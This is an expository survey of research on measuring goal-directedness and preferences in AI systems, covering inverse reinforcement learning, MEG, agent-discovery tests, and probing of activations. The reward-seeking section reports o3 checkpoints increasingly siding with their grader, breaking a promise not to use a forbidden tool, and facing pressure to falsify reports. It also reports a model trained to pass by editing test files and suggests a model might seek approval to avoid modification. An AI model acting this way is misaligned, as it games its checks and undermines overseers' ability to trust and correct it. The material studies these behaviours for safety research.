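An observer may know roughly how bad an agent's choices are without knowing what kind of errors cause them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer state a limit $\epsilon$, for each of several imperfect demonstrators, on how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

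Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators together rule out every badly wrong reward, the set can narrow to rewards under which the truly best behaviour is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. Methods based on maximum entropy or on rankings of the demonstrators can keep a fixed error in cases where this method becomes arbitrarily accurate. A reward that is equal everywhere always stays in the set, so the observer still needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

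The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. Suppose a chess program could have achieved any result, but loses 80% of its games and wins the rest. Suppose also that its reward divides one point between winning and losing. The program falls 0.2 short of the best possible reward if the whole point goes to losing, and 0.8 short if it goes to winning. An observer who declares that the program falls at most 0.3 short will conclude that it does not want only to win. With a limit of 0.8, the program could want only to win or only to lose, and with a limit of 1 the method excludes nothing, whatever the program's record.

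## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that fits a system's behaviour even if the system has no goal. An observer using a criterion based on prediction can also conclude that the system has no goal, because the observer checks whether assuming a goal predicts the behaviour better than some alternative does. Dennett left this comparison to the observer's judgement. Several researchers have since turned it into a calculation, and their results differ partly because they compare goals with different alternatives.

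### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. An observer can describe it as a device, by listing how it responds to its inputs, or as an agent, by naming a utility function and assuming the system acts to maximise it, with occasional errors.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the position. But "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its reactions, which would consist of a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights.

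To calculate a probability, the observer gives every device on a list a prior weight and averages their predictions. Let $M_d$ be the probability that this average assigns to the system's actual outputs, given its inputs, and let $M_g$ be the same for a list of agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

In theory, the weights could come from Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which penalises every extra bit of description. But a device can contain a program that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this effect, but it doesn't count the time the listed agents spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling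 the penalty for the length of the utility function, which is rather arbitrary.

Their experiments used shorter lists. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is in the next cell and to its own last move, so there are 24 possible situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. An agent wants one of the four balloons. It takes a best step with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other step otherwise, and the observer averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each list assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

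| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because a device that reacts only to its immediate surroundings would be unlikely to reach the balloon.

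For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues had to modify the method to let an agent's goal change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agents' figure is 92.1, and the observer concludes that the triangle is a device. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the path, which penalises any explanation that relies on frequent changes.

For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than either list. The 92% is therefore the result of comparing two poor explanations, and the formula cannot reject both.

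### Patterns without inputs or outputs

This method can only be used once someone has identified the system, its inputs and its outputs. Oesterheld's rule for patterns in a cellular automaton doesn't require this. To apply Bayes' theorem, he treats "this pattern has the goal $u$" as equivalent to "whoever chose this pattern had the goal $u$". The second statement describes how the pattern might have arisen, so an observer can in principle assign it a probability. But the first statement can be false when the second is true. For example, few people would say that a mousetrap wants to catch mice, although the person who set it does.

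Oesterheld leaves both main terms in his formula unspecified. One is the prior probability of each utility function, for which he suggests Solomonoff's prior. The other is the probability that a roughly rational chooser would pick a given pattern. Calculating it requires an agreed theory of rational choice, and he points out that philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent should consider only what its choice causes or also what its choice is evidence for.

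Even with both terms filled in, nobody could compute the result, because it requires summing over all possible utility functions. This also makes the proposal hard to criticise. Oesterheld worries that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might outweigh everything else when he adds up welfare across all patterns, but nobody can do the calculation to check.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

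*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more practical measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which replaces the list of devices with a single alternative, choosing at random. MEG is roughly how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The observer's hypothesis is that the mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. This leaves open how competent the mouse is. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, the observer therefore finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies make up the set $\Pi_U$, and the score uses whichever of them best predicts the mouse's actual policy $\pi$:

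$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for a decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

With a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ are the Boltzmann-rational policies with different values of $\beta$. The policy that best predicts this mouse has $\beta=\log 2$ and, like the mouse, moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its expected log-probability is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\log\frac12=-0.69$, so the mouse scores $-0.50-(-0.69)=0.19$. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores $0-(-0.69)=0.69$, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

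The score measures evidence. Ten moves by the 0.8 mouse typically raise the odds of the cheese hypothesis over chance about sevenfold, while ten moves by the perfect mouse raise them 1,024-fold. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they involve more decisions.

To find $\beta$ in a task with many steps, the algorithm computes the Boltzmann policy for some starting value and compares its average utility with the system's. It raises $\beta$ if the system's average is higher and lowers it if the system's average is lower. The 0.8 mouse averages $0.8-0.2=0.6$. A model with $\beta=0$ averages zero, so the algorithm raises $\beta$ until the model also averages 0.6, at $\beta=\log2$. If the observer does not know the utility function, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and $\beta$ together. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is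 a lower bound on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour.

### Scale, influence and sign

Doubling a utility function does not change the score, because the observer can halve $\beta$ and get the same predictions. If the observer fixed $\beta$ at 1, doubling the utility function would make a mouse that always reached the cheese seem more goal-directed, raising the expected log-probability from $-0.13$ to $-0.018$.

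The score is zero for any utility that the system cannot affect, such as one that depends only on the weather. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is simply to move at random, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, this time with $\beta=-\log2$. The score measures how unlikely it is that the system's success or failure is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely by accident as consistently finding it. WorstFish therefore scores as high for the goal of winning as for the goal of losing. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance. The sign would then show whether WorstFish tends to win or lose, but its moves would still fit the reversed-sign interpretation,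 on which it wants to win and chooses badly.

### What the observer measures

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must pass a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they widened the goal to three squares, the best policy scored 16.8, because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it.

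When the utility function was left open, however, the wider goal scored 33.6. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its moves better than the reward it was optimising did. An observer who attributed the most predictive goal to the agent would have picked one that was too narrow.

Errors caused a similar problem. An agent that departed from the best policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ scored 2.4 when measured against its real reward, but 26.1 when the algorithm could choose the utility function. This is probably because Boltzmann policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was equally likely to make either.

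The score also depends on which variables the utility function includes. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the system can count as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid this problem by defining utility over other variables, such as the resulting state of the world. However, an observer who leaves out the variable the system's goal depends on may then get a misleadingly low score.

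The score also cannot distinguish a final goal from some of the means to it. Suppose the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for its final position as for eating. This helps detect long-term goals, because evidence of them appears early, but a high score for final position does not show whether the mouse would still go there if the cheese were somewhere else.

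It is also easy for a goal to predict behaviour better than chance. A thermostat that always switches at the right moment scores very highly for controlling the temperature, although the comparison with devices makes it a borderline case. A high score shows that a system's behaviour depends closely on an outcome, but a simple mechanism may explain that just as well as a goal.

### Consistency instead of prediction

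In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent. They do not compare predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state and has to infer it from observations.

The observer needs to know the machine's internal states $m$, how inputs change them, and which output $\omega(m)$ each one produces. An interpretation then consists of a decision problem and a map $\psi$ that assigns a belief to each internal state. It has to meet two conditions. When an input changes the machine's state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' theorem derives from the old belief and the input. And the output must always be the best action given the current belief:

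$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the decision problem.

In one example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. Biehl and Virgo show that the number can serve as the probability of a hidden condition in a known decision problem, and that the machine updates this probability correctly and acts on it optimally. The hidden condition need not exist, because the test requires beliefs to be consistent, not true. The test excludes most real systems, since a machine that only approximates Bayes' theorem fails it.

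McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, apply the same idea to behaviour alone. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An interpretation is an imagined environment with a success signal that can occur at any step. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment.

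Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because any behaviour is optimal if success is impossible or guaranteed. Every deterministic system also has a more specific interpretation, in which any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. There are usually many others, because the observer can change the goal and the believed environment together.

The interpretation can also misrepresent the odds that a rational agent would accept. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that it has just succeeded, in which case only action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B will work now. The agent cannot tell which happened. Since it needs only one success, it should choose B, as if it were certain that it had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that updating beliefs on the assumption of no success so far always gives a permissible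 interpretation, as long as the agent's reasoning has no limits. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from its choice of B could therefore conclude that it was sure it had failed, even though it thought failure unlikely.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents at all, which is how Orseau and colleagues try to use it. The gridworld experiment avoids the difficulty only because its list contains just four goals. If the list also included wanting to run in circles, that goal would be about as simple as a device that runs in circles, and the two explanations would score almost equally instead of the device clearly winning. The verdicts are informative only if the observer has some reason to leave such goals off the list. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework does not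 yet include a way to rank permissible interpretations.

### Missing cheese, finer goals and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their objections concern MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so they argue that wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it, and that any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every mouse in that grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because no behaviour in that grid provides evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The example works better as a warning about test design,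 since even a mouse that loves cheese will score zero if the test includes none.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how the observer models the situation. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, all policies achieve the same utility, so the score is again zero. The score can be positive only if the observer also lets utility depend on something the mouse controls, such as its route.

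The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Suppose it faces four doors, two with cheese behind them, and always chooses the nearer of those two. If it wants any cheese, the best prediction is an even split between the two doors, which scores $\log\frac12-\log\frac14=0.69$. If it wants the nearest cheese, the prediction is perfect and scores 1.39. MEG gives the narrower goal the higher score, although the mouse may want any cheese and choose the nearer door only because it takes less effort to reach. The cliff experiment produced the same error.

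An observer can distinguish some of these goals by moving the cheese or offering a different kind. But no set of tests can cover every distinction, so the observer has to decide which distinctions matter for their purpose.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the standard single-agent formula no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the mice respond to each other in turn, an observer could instead hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. The score would then be well defined, but it might not predict what the first mouse would do once the second changed its strategy, which is a serious limitation for AI systems that interact with people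 or with each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure only how well a model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once the observer has fixed the variables, the possible goals and the situations, the score does not depend on anyone's opinion. The objection does refute the claim that a single score holds for every such choice.

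### Willingness and ability

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may want it badly but have poor eyesight, or see it perfectly well but make little effort. MEG gives both mice a score of 0.19. To separate them, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

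$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best, given ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R$ is the total reward for the task. The mouse averages 0.6, and a mouse moving at random would average 0. If a separate test shows that the mouse can tell only 80% of the time where the cheese is, the highest average it could get is also 0.6, so its goal-directedness is 1. If it can always tell, the highest possible average is 1, so its goal-directedness is 0.6.

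Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models that stacked simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block as carefully as it did in that test. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with interference from random moves and Wikipedia excerpts.

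They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since replaced by newer models. Most of the tested models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

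The scores differed from ordinary performance. No model planned and built two towers perfectly, but those two models scored very high on this task because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building alone but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap between its predicted and actual performance.

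This method assumes that a model understands how the small tasks fit together and makes a full effort on them. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, and that the length of the conversation did not explain the drop in performance. A low score still has more than one interpretation. For example, developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and it may stop measuring to pursue that goal instead. The score measures commitment to the goal in the prompt and gives no direct information about other preferences.

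Ability also complicates the results of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model could see a whole grid and had to reach a goal square. It chose the best moves less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, but this may show only that those grids were harder. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model did not seem to favour particular directions.

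The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. The model may have a slight preference for collecting keys, or it may have expected to need one.

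## Tests that change the situation or look inside the system

The language model that collected useless keys may like keys, or it may have expected a locked door. Telling the model that the key opens nothing might distinguish these interpretations, but more runs on the same grids would not. Once told, a model that had expected a door should ignore the key, while one that likes keys should still collect it. Such a test needs a condition in which the rival interpretations imply different behaviour. Swapping the doors created one for the agent that might have wanted either a button or a room. If nobody can create such a condition, the observer needs evidence beyond behaviour, such as a record of what happens inside the system.

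### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency using such tests. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may happen to be the ideal shape for blocking a pipe, but its shape would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

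In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would match the cheese-seeker in the original set-up and differ from it in both of the others.

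The mouse must be able to learn about each change, because no agent can adapt to a change it doesn't know about. Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the trial until the mouse's behaviour settles.

A further experiment distinguishes a goal from a means to it, which the predictive score in the previous section could not do. The experimenter delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then changes the ice. A mouse that wants to be on the right for its own sake will still adapt to the ice, but one that only wants cheese has no reason to. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location when its choice no longer affects where it goes. This rules out things that change for unrelated reasons, such as a door that sticks in damp weather whether or not anyone uses it.

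An algorithm works out from the experiments which variable is the decision and which is the goal, but the observer must choose the list of variables and know how to measure and set each one. The observer must also separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is on one trial, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is on every trial. If the list leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the goal. If a robot and the person it helps share a goal, the algorithm will count them as one agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes mechanism variables, although the version without them describes essentially the same causal facts.

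Like the predictive score, the algorithm does not determine the sign of a preference. To tell whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, the observer has to assume, as Kenton and colleagues do, that the mouse chooses well.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed unless someone retrains them. Similarly, if Lichess ruled that the checkmated player wins, WorstFish would play on as before and start winning, while its author would probably rewrite it. The goal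 of losing would then belong to the author and the bot together. A language model, however, can respond to a change without retraining if its prompt describes the change.

### Setting two motives against each other

The same approach can distinguish a language model that tries to do what its developers want from one that tries to do what its grader rewards. The grader is an automated system that scores the model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The two models act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, which is usually the case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

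Stating the new belief in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. The researchers instead trained models further on invented memos, news articles and papers from a world in which the belief is true. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference. The documents described what graders, users or developers prefer but never showed AI models acting on those preferences, because a model might then have copied the behaviour.

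Teaching a model a single belief gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Similarly, in a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began using them.

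Højmark and colleagues therefore taught two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader for, users against})-R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To average across tasks, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

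They first tried the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, sided with it over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

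They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gap between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

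| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that put the leadership first would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

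The method also measured a larger gap after training that rewarded cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On comprehensions, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training of another model, Kimi K2.5, raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

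A change in the gap is more informative than the size of any one gap. The documents about the grader may have been more convincing than those about the leadership, which would inflate every gap in the grader's favour. But the early and late versions of o3 were given the same documents, so this cannot explain why the gap grew. Højmark and colleagues also found that the results were not adequately explained by later versions being better at absorbing the documents.

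A gap of zero would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and models did not always recall the new beliefs during complex tasks. Smith and colleagues warn that this kind of training sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

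The experiment shows which authority a model follows when two conflict, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to keep its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Distinguishing them would require another condition, such as one in which the model believes approval no longer protects it from modification.

### Known goals and unknown world models

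Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new condition before running the experiment. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent maximises expected utility, the observer knows its utility function, and the agent correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the original environment. However, the observer does not know the agent's world model, meaning what the agent believes causes those effects.

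In their example, an AI system wants patients to recover and chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the original data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Patients who both have healthy blood pressure and recover make up 20% of all patients given treatment A and 40% of all patients given treatment B. The system then has to treat patients who all take a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

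For the 40% whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, the drug changes nothing. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so the system may believe that all of them would recover or that none would. The expected recovery rate under each treatment could therefore be anywhere in these ranges:

- Treatment A: from 0.2 to $0.2+0.6=0.8$.
- Treatment B: from 0.4 to $0.4+0.6=1$.

The system's preference for B over A, measured as the difference in expected recovery, lies between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1-0.2=0.8$. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer cannot rule out a preference for either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the original data but recommend different treatments for people on the drug.

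When the observer has no other information about the patient, the general rule is that the system will certainly reject A if

$$P_B(\text{recover},z)>P_A(\text{recover},z)+1-P_A(z),$$

where $z$ is the condition that the change imposes, here healthy blood pressure. The left side is the worst case for B and the right side is the best case for A. Prediction is easier when $z$ was already common. If 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure, and the shares with healthy blood pressure who recovered were 40% under A and 80% under B, then A could reach at most 0.6 while B could not fall below 0.8. The observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

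Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range, much as it does in inverse reinforcement learning. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, its behaviour in one environment does not rule out any decision. The preference for B over A could then be anything from $-1$ to 1.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong, the lower limit on its preference for B falls from $-0.4$ to about $-0.55$. The problem is more serious if the system has learned to pursue a goal other than recovery. The observer can conclude nothing if that goal has no known connection with recovery, but if the system counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes by its own standard, the lower limit is $-0.64$.

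These results also limit what an observer can learn from the system's choice once it meets the new patients. If it picks A, it may have a different goal, or it may want patients to recover and believe that A works better with the drug. Changing the environment can therefore distinguish two goals only if the observer knows what the agent believes about the change. In the mouse example, the observer gained that knowledge from repeated trials. If a system meets a condition only once, an observer might try to read its world model from its internal states.

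### Reading goals, maps and plans from activations

A neural network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Researchers can train a separate, smaller program, often called a probe or classifier, to predict some fact from these activations.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in this way. They reasoned that an agent rewarded in only a few states has to look further ahead than one rewarded almost everywhere. One of their measures for a policy $\pi$ is therefore

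$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{dense rewards})}.$$

If both kinds of reward are equally common and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from sparse rewards, then $G=0.8/0.2=4$.

To apply this to language models, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one random token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. On copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier correctly rated those that learned from one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those that learned from ten, then all.

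This shows that the classifier detected a lasting trace of the training method, but not that the trace has anything to do with goals. Predicting one token of a solution requires no more planning than predicting all of them, so the comparison with an agent that works towards a distant reward is loose. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary. It would be stronger if copies with high scores pursued some outcome more persistently than the others did.

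In their study of GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes, Arghal and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the model's moves made sense given its own picture of the maze. They trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before the model began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. It usually located the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but often missed walls. A simpler linear probe reached only 39% accuracy on grids where the main one reached 76%, which suggests that the model does not store the map in a simple form.

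The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, so many apparent failures may have come from a wrong map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Part of this 58% may be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so some mistakes will look optimal even on an inaccurate map. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze, slightly more than on the decoded map, so the decoded map did not capture all the information the model had about the maze.

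Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases using activations from before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but made longer plans harder to decode, and the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%.

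Being able to read a map from the model's activations does not show that the model uses the map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the model's choices. Changing all layers at once affected the choices, but only when the changes were made at the tokens describing the maze or just before the model gave its move. The map may therefore be a by-product of whatever guides the moves.

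### When an internal state counts as a preference

Even if the map guided the model's moves, it would be a belief, because a model with a preference for avoiding the goal square would need the same map. To find a preference, a researcher must look for a state that represents how favourably the system regards each option, and rule out states that merely correlate with its choices.

An internal state that represents a preference should vary with the options. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee, and some activation is higher for tea. That activation may reflect how much the model favours tea, or it may reflect that tea was listed first. Swapping the order would distinguish these explanations. So would replacing the tea with a worse one, since a preference should weaken when the option gets worse.

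The representation of a preference should also cause the model's choice. If a researcher raises the activation for coffee and changes nothing else, the model should pick coffee more often. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5. Steering the model against that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the representation could be a belief about what the grader checks, and changing that belief would also change behaviour. To show that they have changed a preference, researchers would also need to check that the model's factual answers stay the same. In the tea example, the model should still describe both drinks correctly.

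Finally, the state should generalise. An activation that predicts choices between drinks but not between a drink and a biscuit may be part of a narrow habit. Similarly, results from probing one persona's preferences may not hold for the model's other personas. Smith and colleagues note that a probe can work on new examples only if some consistent mechanism, or a consistent side effect of one, underlies the behaviour. A probe could not generalise across the replies of a machine that looked them up in storage, however deceptive they seemed.

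The engine inside WorstFish has a state that would pass all these tests. The engine scores each move, and raising a move's score would make the bot less likely to play it, in every position. These results would not establish whether the bot wants to lose or has a bug.

Failing to find such a state does not show that a system has no preferences. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can rely on this pattern even if nothing inside the program represents discovered attacks and its search arrives at each one separately. A preference could be spread through a system's processing in the same way. Interpretationists would still count it as a preference if it predicted behaviour well, but someone who thinks a preference must be a distinct inner state would not.

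### When goals and beliefs are both uncertain

Many of these tests require the observer to hold a system's beliefs fixed while examining its preferences. This is hard with language models, because changing the prompt can change what a model believes, what it wants, or only the role it is playing.

Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they think the instruction changed its belief about its identity. In another case, the instructions cast Gemini as a secret service agent guarding documents after a breach. When the president asked about the documents, Gemini said they were safe, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture. When the researchers told models in scenarios like this to stop role-playing, the models nearly always gave their real identity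 again. So when a model says something false, it may be mistaken, acting a part or trying to mislead, and each explanation implies a different goal.

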